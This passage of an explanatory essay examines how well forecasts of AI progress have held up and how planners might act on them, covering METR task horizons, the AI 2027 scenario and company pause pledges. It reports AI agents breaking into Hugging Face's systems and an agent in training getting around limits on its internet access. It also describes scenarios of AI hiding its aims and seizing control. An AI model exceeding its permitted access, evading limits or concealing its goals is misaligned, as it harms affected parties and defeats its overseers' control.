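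She was more worried by what she called complex cluelessness, in which people have some reasons to expect an action's unforeseen effects to be good on balance, other reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. Paying for mosquito nets saves children from malaria and also changes the size of future populations. A larger population might produce more inventions or put more strain on land and water.

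In the numerical example, a small change in the odds is enough to upset the balance. If each of the 1,000 effects has a 50.5% chance of being good, they add 10 to the expected value, and if the chance is 49.5%, they subtract 10. To be sure that the act is worth doing, a person would have to know that the chance is above 49.95%. None of the forecasters or statistical methods tested on trials comes close to that precision, even over ten years. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the effects cancel out when nothing favors either side, but not when there are conflicting arguments about whether they are more likely to be good or bad.

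Defenders of long-range planning can reply that most effects fade, as the bombing of Japanese cities suggests. Changing who is born also makes little difference to most averages, because one set of a million children will probably be much like another. This reply is weaker where one person or event can change a whole society, which is why Lenman's example of Hitler is effective.

Christian Tarsney examined a related objection to longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. In "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism", he supposed that an action might put the world into a better state, such as one in which humanity survives, but that later events could remove the difference. If there is a constant chance r each year of such an event, the difference lasts for 1/r years on average, and

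expected value = chance of success × yearly benefit ÷ r

Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of securing a benefit of 1,000 a year, and the alternative is a certain benefit of 1 today. If r is 1%, the project is worth 0.1, so the alternative is better. If r is 0.01%, the project is worth 10. Suppose instead that the planner is 99% sure that r is 1%, but thinks there is a 1% chance that r is 0.0001%. The project is again worth about 10, and nearly all of that value comes from an outcome with a probability of one in 100 million.

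Tarsney reached a similar conclusion with more detailed models. The case for longtermism looks strong for someone who simply maximizes expected value, but it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. A person can reasonably refuse to rely on such probabilities, particularly when nobody can check them. That refusal wouldn't justify ignoring the next forty years, because planners can sometimes learn about that period from trials or historical cases.

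Some decisions also require less foresight because people can revise them. *Prediction*, a paper by Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen, models someone who keeps adjusting to a changing environment. They found that predicting the near future can be much more valuable to that person than predicting the distant future, even when adjusting is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

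## Forecasts and decisions about advanced AI

Most recorded forecasts of AI look only a few years ahead, and enough of their dates have passed for researchers to compare the forecasts with what happened. That record is more useful to a company deciding how to secure its models next year than to a government planning schools and pensions for 2060.

### Forecasters mostly expected slower progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, and experts on those threats. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups had given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve.

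| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9% | 21% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2% | 9% |

The participants were pessimistic about some technology but too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than someone who predicted no change or a continuation of the trend.

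The institute now also surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The forecast looks several years too late, although one reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. With so few problems, luck alone typically moves the score by about 12 points.

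*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, written with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the proof had passed independent technical checks within a week, although the institute that awards the prize had not yet accepted it. An early success doesn't refute the forecast, but if the experts had spread their 60% evenly over 15 years, they would have given any one year only a 4% chance.

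People who already expected fast progress did better at forecasting AI's test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five tests, too low on two and slightly too high on one. They were much less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

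Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders predicted would take six months took six to 18.

These forecasting errors are not independent. If AI improves faster than people expect for one underlying reason, forecasters will be wrong about mathematics, programming and reading all at once. The record is therefore closer to one or two large surprises than to dozens of small ones. This makes it a weak reason to move every forecast earlier, since the next surprise could be that progress is slower than expected.

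### Dates that moved both ways

Forecasts of when AI will match humans' general abilities have moved both later and earlier. At the end of 2024, users of the website Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by about 2031. In February 2026 that date was 2033, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), and by July Metaculus showed October 2032.

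Forecast dates for advanced AI can move later without forecasters becoming more sceptical. Suppose someone thinks that in any given year, if advanced AI hasn't already arrived, there is a 10% chance that it will. Her median date is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without advanced AI, even though her opinion hasn't changed.

In an older analysis by Metaculus, its users' combined forecast on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI had a Brier score of 0.207. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the users did better than guessing but still had a lot of error. Most of the questions were much narrower than when general AI will arrive, so the score is weak evidence of how well users can predict that date.

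### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI could automate programming and then AI research, leading by the end of 2027 to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In one of its two endings, the AI systems take control and kill nearly everyone. At the time of a later survey, most of the team expected events to take longer than in the scenario. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* gives the team's median dates as roughly 2028 to 2033.

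The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The scores measure pace, so 50% means that progress went half as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
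| A company valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the team put the pace at about 65%, giving equal weight to each category of prediction. A simple average of all 15 predictions is higher, at 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70 and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped the predictions of test scores for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one, which may explain some of the increase. They acknowledged that two predictions had failed, since China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort and polls showed little growth in public concern. Both predictions were about politics and opinion, where the scenario has been less accurate than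 on technology.

The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, though they published their calculations. They also point out that a system that could replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, but in early 2028 at 60%.

The team's forecasts have also moved a lot. The predicted dates moved later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median date for automated programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the team was slightly more confident because three forecasting methods agreed, though its members had chosen the inputs to all three.

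In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The team concluded that AI was speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All the forecasters now expected a system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, the boldest forecast among them had been a 50% chance of such a system by the end of 2028.

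METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. By the same method, AI's contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.4 times. If it were at the lower end, the *AI 2027* team would have little reason to change its forecast.

### Extending the task horizon

Many AI forecasts rely on METR's task horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR gives models tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve of success against length. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours.

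If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, then

time to reach a target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|
| 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024 | 10 months |
| About 4¼ months, the middle of the AI Futures Project's assumption | 14 months |
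| 207 days, METR's estimate over a longer period | 23 months |

The forecast date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. In March 2026 METR corrected its method and lowered some recent time horizons by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 89 days, starting 20% lower delays the forecast date by only about a month. But METR's two growth rates give dates more than a year apart, and the gap widens for longer target horizons.

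An earlier forecast also went wrong because it assumed the wrong rate. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the amount of computing that transformative AI might need to estimate when it would arrive. According to a retrospective quoted in a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on companies' spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Compounded over five years, the higher rate gives 65 times as much improvement as the lower one.

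Even the slower METR rate is faster than most experts expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Mythos Preview could already complete 3.1-hour tasks at that success rate while the survey was open. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes 1.4 doublings, or about nine months at the 207-day rate. Progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' date to be right.

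METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has few tasks that long. Suppose ten tasks take longer than 16 hours, and a model has an even chance of completing each. It will typically complete between three and seven, depending on luck, so METR could easily mistake a lucky model for a better one. Adding longer tasks would help, but METR has to measure how long they take people, which is slow and expensive when one attempt lasts a month.

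### Why longer tasks do not predict social change

The horizon also depends on how often a user can accept failure. If Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%, the kind of curve METR fits gives about 70 minutes at 90% and about four minutes at 99%. The last figure is only a rough extrapolation, but it shows why a bank might not let a model run payments on its own, even if the model can complete a two-day programming task half the time.

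The type of task also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts a 90% success rate only for tasks that would take a person hours or days. Much of what managers, doctors and officials do is harder to check than software.

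Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons there are much shorter. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. This seems to contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, but the companies may differ. Research can also speed up even if AI can't complete long projects alone, because people can divide them into shorter tasks. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released comparable data, so nobody can yet check.

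Lifland and colleagues partly agree that horizons are a poor guide. They say it is unclear which horizon, if any, would let a company replace its programmers. They now prefer to measure uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. In their simple model, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until programmers would be about 20 times faster:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (present uplift − 1))

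Kokotajlo's central inputs are an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months. But estimates of present uplift vary widely. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times faster, while a METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks its figures are too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. With the same doubling time, an uplift of 4 gives 13 months and an uplift of 1.04 gives 44 months.

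Even a perfect forecast of AI research would leave its effects on society uncertain. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI research became much faster. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes significant disagreement about how to interpret measurements of such acceleration. Some people expect it to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. A company that can automate its programming may still wait years for customers to reorganize their work or for regulators to approve a product.

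### Forecasts and incidents that slow development

AI companies also react to forecasts and accidents, so reflexivity affects this subject more than most. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, it paused more of its work after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the industry should coordinate to control the speed of progress, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

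Short pauses alone change the trend very little. If the task horizon doubles every 89 days, a complete halt of two weeks leaves it about 10% lower than it would have been, and a halt of six months leaves it about 75% lower. OpenAI paused only some of its work, and its rivals continued theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* (2026) that OpenAI had released new versions of its models by late November.

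A longer, coordinated slowdown would change the dates much more and make forecasts harder to score. If governments heeded a warning about superintelligence and stopped the largest projects, the warning would look wrong, just as a forecast of a measles outbreak does when vaccination prevents it. The *AI 2027* team now avoids this by forecasting only what will happen if development goes as fast as technically possible. This makes the forecast clearer, but nobody can check the forecast if a slowdown occurs, and people may disagree about whether a slowdown was large enough to count.

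Forecasts can also speed up development. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence in 2027 may fund its own project, and investors who believe the same forecast may provide more money for computers. Nobody has measured which reaction is stronger.

### Acting on a scenario or a probability

The *AI 2027* team thinks a detailed story helps people see what they would need to do and when. If AI could automate AI research within a year or two, governments need a way to slow the leading developers before then. The team has published proposals for this, and uses its model to estimate how limits on computing power would delay each stage. The direction of these effect forecasts is plausible, since training large models takes a lot of computing, but there is no past case to check their size against.

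A scenario also makes it easy to notice where events depart from it. But each extra detail makes the whole story less likely, and people may remember the vivid version and forget that its authors expected later dates. Mowshowitz, who thinks automated AI research in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, gives more cautious advice in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. This resembles the robust planning that London's flood engineers use.

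Others would rather act on stated probabilities, as the council could when deciding whether to build its flood wall. Suppose, using invented figures, that a slowdown would do 1 unit of harm and halve the chance of a disaster that would do 100 units. The slowdown is worthwhile if the chance of disaster without it is above 2%. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at about 3%. Under the invented figures, the expert estimate would justify the slowdown, but the superforecaster estimate would not.

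Forecasters' short-term records show who understands test scores, but so far they give a government no reason to prefer one group's long-term estimates to another's. In the same tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on 2025 questions as those who expected them later.

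### Building resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They argue that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from many past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory for calculating the chance. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because firms and institutions change slowly and people are cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

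In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from many kinds of failure and help society recover. Examples include stronger defences against hacking, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organizations. They argue that this would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would leave society dependent on a few systems that could fail.

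Building resilience doesn't require predicting when superintelligence will arrive, but it still depends on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The revenue figures for 2025 are only weak evidence against this. Even enthusiasts underestimated sales by half, but revenue can grow quickly while most workplaces hardly change.

The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. In a joint statement in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that a system as capable as the one in the scenario would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that transparency, outside audits and better monitoring by governments would be useful now.

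### Promises tied to measured abilities

Some companies have tried to avoid having to predict dates by promising to act when a model reaches a stated level of ability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon until specific safeguards are in place. Such a promise takes effect sooner if progress is fast and places little burden on the company if it is slow.

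This works only if the threshold leaves enough time to prepare. The planners of the Thames Barrier subtract the expected rise in sea level during construction. When an ability grows by doubling, a company has to divide instead:

level at which to start = dangerous level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a task horizon of 167 hours is dangerous, and safeguards take a year to build. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, work on the safeguards must start when it reaches 49 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, work must start at about 10 hours, which the best models have already passed. A promise to act when measurements reach a set level therefore requires a forecast of how fast the horizon will grow, but not of the date it will become dangerous.

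Companies also have to keep using the same measure for forecasts to be scored. In its survey, Epoch AI asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people. Nobody could score the answers because OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI more recently proposed pacing development by how well models predict text during the first stage of training. Text prediction would be easier to measure, but it would not directly show whether a model can hack or deceive.

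In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safeguards. According to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (2026), the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

Anthropic had some reason to doubt that pausing would help if its rivals continued. If the leading company is two months ahead and stops for a year, its rivals catch up in two months, so the world gains at most about two months. The *AI 2027* team estimated that the lead at the end of 2025 was zero to two months. A pause would still prevent accidents with the company's own model and might persuade others to stop, but the company would be taking a large risk for an uncertain benefit.

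All of this was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong competitors. The pledge failed because it depended on predicting what the company would be willing to give up once stopping became expensive, which no test of a model could show. Anyone relying on the pledge as a safeguard would have learned of its removal only when Anthropic announced it. A law that applied to all companies would weaken the incentive to break such a promise, though companies in other countries might ignore the law.

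The pauses later in 2026 show that companies will sometimes pause even when they haven't pledged to. Anthropic, for example, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. But the pauses were short, and most came after something had gone wrong.

### When harm is too fast to correct

People can adapt to a problem only if they notice it and respond before the damage becomes permanent. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. The damage was limited, and the companies could investigate and repair their systems. If the agents had been able to cause irreversible damage within a week, the same response would have come too late.

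People who favor early action think future AI systems may be able to hide their aims until they are powerful enough to win. This happens in *AI 2027*, where the first clear warning comes too late to help. The grades for the scenario do not test this. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade the claim that a model shares its developers' aims until something goes seriously wrong. If revenue and test scores grow at 70 or 90% of the scenario's pace, that is evidence about when very capable systems will arrive, but hardly any evidence that they will try to take control.

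Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI system would need real power to cause a catastrophe, and that people would have many chances to withhold it. A model that has proved unreliable in small tasks is unlikely to get control of a power grid. This is a reasonable expectation for power grids because regulated companies run them. It is less reassuring for AI companies, which are already giving their models more and more of the work of building the next ones, in private and under strong competition.

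Whether a forecast this uncertain can justify acting early depends on what the action costs and whether people can undo it. Suppose an audit program costs $100 million a year and guards against an accident that would cost $50 billion. The program pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by at least 0.2 percentage points. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 could accept the program as easily as someone who expects it next year. A worldwide halt to the largest training runs would cost far more, so justifying it requires stronger evidence that the danger is near and that the halt would reduce it.

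The possibility of extinction favors halting AI development before the evidence is complete, because extinction is irreversible and a government can lift a halt that proves unnecessary. But a halt can also do permanent harm. Patients would die waiting for medicines that AI might have helped discover, and the agency enforcing the halt might keep its powers for longer than anyone intended. A government should weigh these harms as well as the risk of extinction, even though extinction would be worse.

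Waiting for more evidence can be worthwhile if the evidence comes soon. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely, one giving a 70% chance that AI will automate AI research in 2027 and the other giving 5%. If it happens, her confidence in the first theory should rise from 50% to 93%. If it doesn't happen, and nobody has slowed development, her confidence should fall to 24%. But if the first theory is right and its holders are also right about the danger, she may learn this too late to act on it.

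### Decisions for two years and for decades

Some measures bring benefits within two years, such as protecting models from theft, testing them before release or training government staff to investigate incidents. Planning them requires forecasts over a period for which people have at least tried to make and score predictions. Because forecasters have lately underestimated technical progress, planners should probably prepare for somewhat faster progress than the median expert expects. If progress turns out slower, they will find out soon and will have wasted a modest amount of money.

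A difference of two years in when a dangerous AI system arrives can matter a lot. A security program that takes 18 months to set up is useful if the system arrives in late 2028, but not if it arrives in early 2027.

A shift of two years hardly matters to a city considering a railway to a new office district. If the line opens in 2036 and runs for forty years, most of its life comes after either date. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AI will outperform highly skilled professionals at nearly all office work before 2100. Assuming it does, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these figures imply about a 60% chance that such AI arrives by 2065, when the line would still be running.

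The city would then need to know how many people would still travel to offices and what the district could become if they did not. No one has a scored record of forecasting these things, and getting the arrival date right would not answer either question. The city can depend less on the forecast by building the line in stages or choosing a route that also serves homes and hospitals.

The hardest decisions combine a short deadline with long-lasting effects. A law passed in 2027 about who may train the largest models could shape who holds power for generations. Legislators would have to time it using forecasts of the next year or two, which are better than guesswork but have often been wrong by a wide margin. They would also have to judge its long-run effects with almost no evidence about how accurately anyone can predict them.
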